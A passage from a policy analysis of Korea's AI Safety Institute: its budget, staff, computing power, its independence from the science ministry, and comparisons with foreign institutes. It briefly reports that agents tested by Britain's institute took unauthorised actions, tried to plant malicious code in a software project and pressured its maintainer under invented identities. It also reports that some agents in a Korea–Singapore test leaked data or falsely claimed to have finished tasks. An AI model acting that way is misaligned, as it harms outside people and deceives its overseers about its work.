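The British institute also has some informal protection. Its website lists long-term funding commitments, an investor as chair and an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The prime minister's office backs it, and its directors can address the prime minister in public, as they did in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. None of this is a legal guarantee, but it makes quiet interference riskier for a minister.

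The British institute provides some evidence that a body inside a ministry can publish bad news. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Wählisch recounts that the institute disclosed the incident and admitted it had not been actively monitoring the agents. The institute was honest about its own failure, but publishing a finding that spoiled one of its minister's flagship projects would be a harder test.

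Britain and the United States also show that a parent ministry can redirect its institute openly. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and ten days later he wrote to the chair of the responsible Commons committee (Kyle 2025). When it changed its name, the institute dropped bias and free speech from its work to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. Later that year the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness.

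A Korean minister would find this harder to do in a speech, because Article 12 names the institute and lists its tasks. The minister could still shift money from one task to another. To protect against such shifts, Wählisch recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. None of these requires a separate body.

### Germany's choice of legal form

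Germany had the chance to learn from earlier institutes before founding its own. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (why.berlin, 2026) reports that the National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute without regulatory powers, and that the digital and interior ministries set it up jointly in Berlin. For now, it draws on staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. The government has not settled the institute's permanent legal form.

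Pralle and colleagues see promise in a limited company wholly owned by the German federal government, modeled on SPRIND, a state company that funds high-risk inventions. German rules normally stop federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND's statute lets it make exceptions for compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry over part of its annual funding into later years, which would help an institute whose testing priorities can change within weeks.

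These arguments are mostly about hiring and speed. A company would not be independent of the government, which as sole shareholder would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. The flexibility would come from special legislation rather than the company form, so Korea might get some of the same benefits by giving the institute its own pay and budget rules inside ETRI.

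Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, supports setting up the institute as a state-owned company with the digital ministry clearly in the lead. Bitkom argues that a single lead ministry would keep strategy coherent, reduce coordination work and allow quick decisions. But it wants the institute to stay out of competitiveness policy and the expansion of data centres, so that the institute can resist political capture. Korea's institute has a single lead ministry but no such restriction, since one of its stated missions is to help Korean companies.

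## What the record shows on money, staff, testing and access

When Lee Jeong-heon called for the institute's legal independence, Lee's office also released figures on its size from the science ministry and the institute. 김 reports that the institute's evaluation office had seven people in September 2026. One of them works on law and norms, so only six do technical testing.

The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won (about $6.6 million). Lee's office compared it with the budgets of three counterparts abroad.

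| Country | Annual budget, in won | Multiple of Korea's | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 8.9 billion | 1 | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical |
| Britain | about 121.6 billion | 13.7 | about 200 in all, over 100 of them technical |
| United States | about 23.2 billion | 2.6 | 34, with plans for 80 |
| Japan | over 80 billion | at least 9 | 31, with plans for 60 this year and about 200 later |

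Some of the staff figures include more types of employee than others. The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compares Britain's 200 staff with Korea's six, but the 200 include everyone at the British institute. Britain still has more than 16 times as many technical staff as Korea. Part of Japan's budget is supplementary and may not recur.

The British and Japanese economies are each roughly twice the size of Korea's, but that explains only a small part of the gap in spending. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Korea's, so the United States spends less on its institute, relative to its economy, than Korea does. Korea's institute is small, but it compares much less favorably with Britain's than with America's.

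### Whether independence would bring more money

The institute's budget is about 0.09% of the government's 2026 AI budget, which ITIF puts at 10.1 trillion won. That figure dates from September 2025, before the National Assembly voted on it, but if the total were 10% higher or lower, the share would still be between 0.08% and 0.1%.

The science ministry's AI budget is a fairer comparison. The ministry proposed 9.42 trillion won for 2027, up 84.3% from 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That implies about 5.1 trillion won in 2026, of which the institute received less than 0.2%. The ministry wants to spend 4.7 trillion won of the 2027 budget on a frontier model (The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model*, 2026), more than 500 times the institute's 2026 budget.

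The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 and kept the ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. 김 gives no separate sum for the institute. The ministry had proposed 27.4 billion won for all AI safety and trust work, which lawmakers criticised at the October audit. 박 notes that this sum also has to pay for work against deepfakes and for ethics and impact assessments.

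That proposal was 36% higher than the 2026 total, so the 2026 total must have been about 20 billion won. Even if the institute received the whole increase of about 7 billion won, its budget would rise to only about 16 billion won, less than a seventh of the current budget of Britain's institute.

The government has plenty of money for AI. President Lee Jae Myung promised 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure (Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The institute is small because the government has chosen to spend the money elsewhere, and a separate institute would still have to persuade the same government to give it more.

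The foreign figures also weaken the case for separation, though Lee cites them in support of it. The British, American and Japanese institutes all have more money than Korea's, even though they too come under ministries. A government can evidently fund an institute well without making it legally independent.

Control over hiring is a better argument for independence. Suppose an experienced evaluator costs 200 million won a year, including overheads. Six more would double the institute's technical team and cost 1.2 billion won a year, about 13% of its budget. If the institute could afford that by cutting other work, but ETRI would not create the posts or pay enough to fill them, controlling its own hiring would help even with no new money. Lee says the institute's place inside ETRI limits its recruitment, but the published figures do not include vacancies, salaries or rejected offers, so it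 is hard to tell how much of the shortage comes from ETRI's rules.

Part of the shortage of specialists comes from the labour market. Park Ji-hwan, who heads Think for BL, a company that trains specialists in AI reliability, told 김 that Korea has public programmes to train people for AI, chips and security, but none with a proper curriculum for testing whether AI is reliable. Kim Myuhng-joo, the institute's director, told ZDNet Korea that specialist companies should test particular fields rather than leave every test to the institute, because testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted. A separate institute would face the same shortage.

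### Five servers

The institute uses five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office says five is too few to test the largest models thoroughly, or to test models without safeguards. Evaluators run those tests to find out what a model could do for someone who removed its safeguards.

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes, so one copy of the model would fill most of two servers before testing began. Newer chips have more memory, but testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, adds to the computing load. Kim says that testing them means watching long tasks from start to finish and repeating them many times.

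The institute needs less computing power to test a model that stays on its developer's servers, because it can send questions over the internet. But it has to run downloaded models itself, and those are the ones it can test without anyone's permission.

Britain's institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth £1.5 billion. That sum pays for machines that many researchers share, so it should not be added to the institute's annual budget. Korea could expand its own institute's computing power cheaply, because the science ministry has already bought 13,000 GPUs. Korea's institute now has about 40, if its servers have eight each, as is common. Assigning it 1% of the ministry's GPUs, or 130, could quadruple its computing power with no change in the law. A separate institute would still have to ask the ministry for them.

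### Tests of the ministry's own models

The models that the ministry funds are the best place to look for signs of pressure on the institute's tests. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the national model project began with five teams and now has three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. In the November interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim listed the project's safety evaluation among the institute's achievements. The interview gives no results and does not mention who commissioned the tests or which model versions the institute tested.

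The ministry's published scores for the project's second round suggest that safety mattered little to the selection. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry allotted 40 of 100 points to benchmarks, 35 to outside experts' judgement and 25 to users. None of the items was a test by the institute. Safety appeared only as one of seven fields, along with mathematics and Korean, in a 15-point benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, another government body. If the seven fields counted equally, safety was worth about two points.

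The four teams also scored almost the same on that benchmark. The best scored 13.4 and the average was 13.05, so the worst scored at least 12, and all seven fields together separated first from last by at most 1.4 points. The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality, meaning that the team had developed it independently, but 서 mentions no such standard for safety. The institute may have reported its findings to the ministry privately, but there is no public sign that they affected which team was eliminated.

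For each item, the ministry published only the winning team's score and, in most cases, the average. It explained that the project was meant to help Korean AI companies grow, and that it had weighed the effects on companies as well as fairness and transparency in deciding how much to release. Most of these scores measure performance rather than danger, and it is normal for a funder to spare a losing company some embarrassment. But a safety evaluator should not let companies' interests influence what it tells the public about their models, and the institute works under a ministry that has done so.

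An outside company was more open. The ministry had commissioned Artificial Analysis, a private firm that tests AI models from around the world, to measure performance for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Artificial Analysis published all four scores on its own index a week before the ministry released its breakdown: 47 for Motif Technologies, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, as 서 reported on 13 August. LG had come first on benchmarks in the first round, and the ministry later eliminated Motif. The public could therefore see that the eliminated team had the best result on this index, and could ask why, but it had no comparable scores for safety.

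The episode gives some support to both sides. As supporters of separation would expect, a tester that did not depend on the ministry for its budget or senior posts published results that were awkward for the ministry. But the ministry had chosen the tester and let it publish, so a ministry that promotes AI can tolerate an independent test it agreed to in advance.

The project's third round, which 서 expects in early 2027, will give the ministry another chance to show how it treats safety results. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has criticised the project's evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards", according to Nam, and has promised to complete the round. The ministry could set a minimum safety standard for it and publish the institute's findings on each model.

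### Forty-two models and one published case

The institute has also not published detailed results for most of its testing. In May 2026 it listed 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list includes the models' names and the kinds of tests but no detailed results, according to 이. The institute averaged about one model every 12 days, so with such a small team, many of the tests were probably short.

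The main exception is Kanana, a model from Kakao. The institute tested it with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, and presented the test as Korea's first AI safety evaluation. Kakao failed to win a place in the national project, but one published case is too little to establish that the institute publishes results only for models outside it. Kakao is also one of the institute's partners and may have agreed to publication because it liked the result. The institute also took part in testing AI systems for the National Assembly before they went into use.

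이 reports that people in the industry think the institute was reluctant to publish because the results would have shown how far Korean models, including those in the national project, trailed models from the big foreign companies. If they are right, the institute protected the ministry's project, whether or not anyone asked it to. But 이 does not name these people or report that any of them saw the institute make such a decision, so their explanation is an informed guess.

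The institute began to change its practice in June 2026, when it published a detailed report on tests it had run with Singapore's AI safety institute. The tests examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Some agents did their tasks well but were careless with data, and some claimed to have finished a job without using the tools it required. The report calls the models A, B and C, so readers can't tell which products to avoid.

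Kim promised that the institute would publish as much as possible about future tests unless the company refused, and said it might hide a model's name at a company's request. This is an improvement, but it gives developers a veto over publication. Independence from the ministry would not remove that veto, because the institute would still need developers' cooperation. The Assembly could limit the veto with a rule letting developers keep trade secrets out of a report but not suppress the result.

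No published evidence shows that the ministry or ETRI has changed, delayed or suppressed a safety test. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can check so little. If an observer puts the chance of interference at 20% and expects one case in ten to become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to about 18%. If the institute published enough for outsiders to detect seven cases in ten, hearing of none would lower it to about 7%.

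To make interference easy to detect, the institute would have to announce its tests before running them, then publish the version tested, the date, the scores and any changes the ministry or the developer had requested. It could do this from inside ETRI if the ministry let it. The disclosures would also protect the ministry, which cannot easily prove that it has left the institute alone.

### Access to unreleased models

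The institute can test a model that is already on the market much as any customer could. Kim most wants access before release, when the developer can still fix the model, but companies do not offer this voluntarily.

The institute's June 2026 agreement with OpenAI does not appear to give it the right to test models before their release. According to 박, the two sides will share knowledge about methods and benchmarks for testing dangerous capabilities, and exchange technical information to help develop tests suited to Korean language and society. 이 adds that they plan to run joint tests with the institute's own Korean data. Neither account mentions such a right, a deadline for handing over a model or a right to publish the test results.

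박 also expects the agreement to help Korea find out how much computation OpenAI uses in training. The heaviest duties in the AI Basic Act depend on that figure, and as of June no model had reached the threshold. The government needs developers' help to check the figure, so enforcing the law depends partly on their goodwill.

The ministry helped with the OpenAI agreement through its own earlier agreement with the company and through a vice minister, who discussed safety cooperation with senior OpenAI staff twice in 2026. In April the ministry also signed an agreement with Google DeepMind, under which the institute is discussing testing methods.

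OpenAI had already signed agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, all of which are part of government, so placing an institute under a ministry does not stop a developer from cooperating. The published terms do not list what OpenAI has shared with each institute, so they cannot show whether an institute's being under a ministry leads developers to withhold anything.

Foreign governments can also block access to models. In June 2026 the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). If the United States blocks a model's export, the Korean institute loses access whether or not it belongs to a ministry. Korea would have to negotiate an exception for safety testing, and ministers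 are better placed to do that than the head of a small laboratory.

Compulsory access would need a law. Kim Sung-won's bill, which would let the state designate and manage dangerous models, comes closest among the recent proposals, but it does not clearly give the institute a right to test a model before release. The ministry can already demand data from companies when it suspects a breach, but that is little help with a new model that has not broken any rule.

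Kim also wants access to information after an accident. Investigators need the AI system's logs, which record what it was told to do and what it did, to find out whether a user's instructions or the AI's own mistake caused the harm. Kim has proposed procedures for getting such information from abroad when an accident there harms Korean users. Meanwhile, the institute is collecting reports from the public. In November the institute and the ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers, and the institute hopes to open a website for public reports in early 2027. People can report problems without a developer's permission, but only in products that are already in use.

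The ministry has the most influence over the models it pays for. It has not settled the details of its frontier project, so it could still require any developer it funds to give the institute the finished model, and enough time to test it, before release. The funding contract could also let the institute publish its findings without the ministry's approval. None of this needs a new law, and the same terms would work if the Assembly later separated the institute from the ministry.
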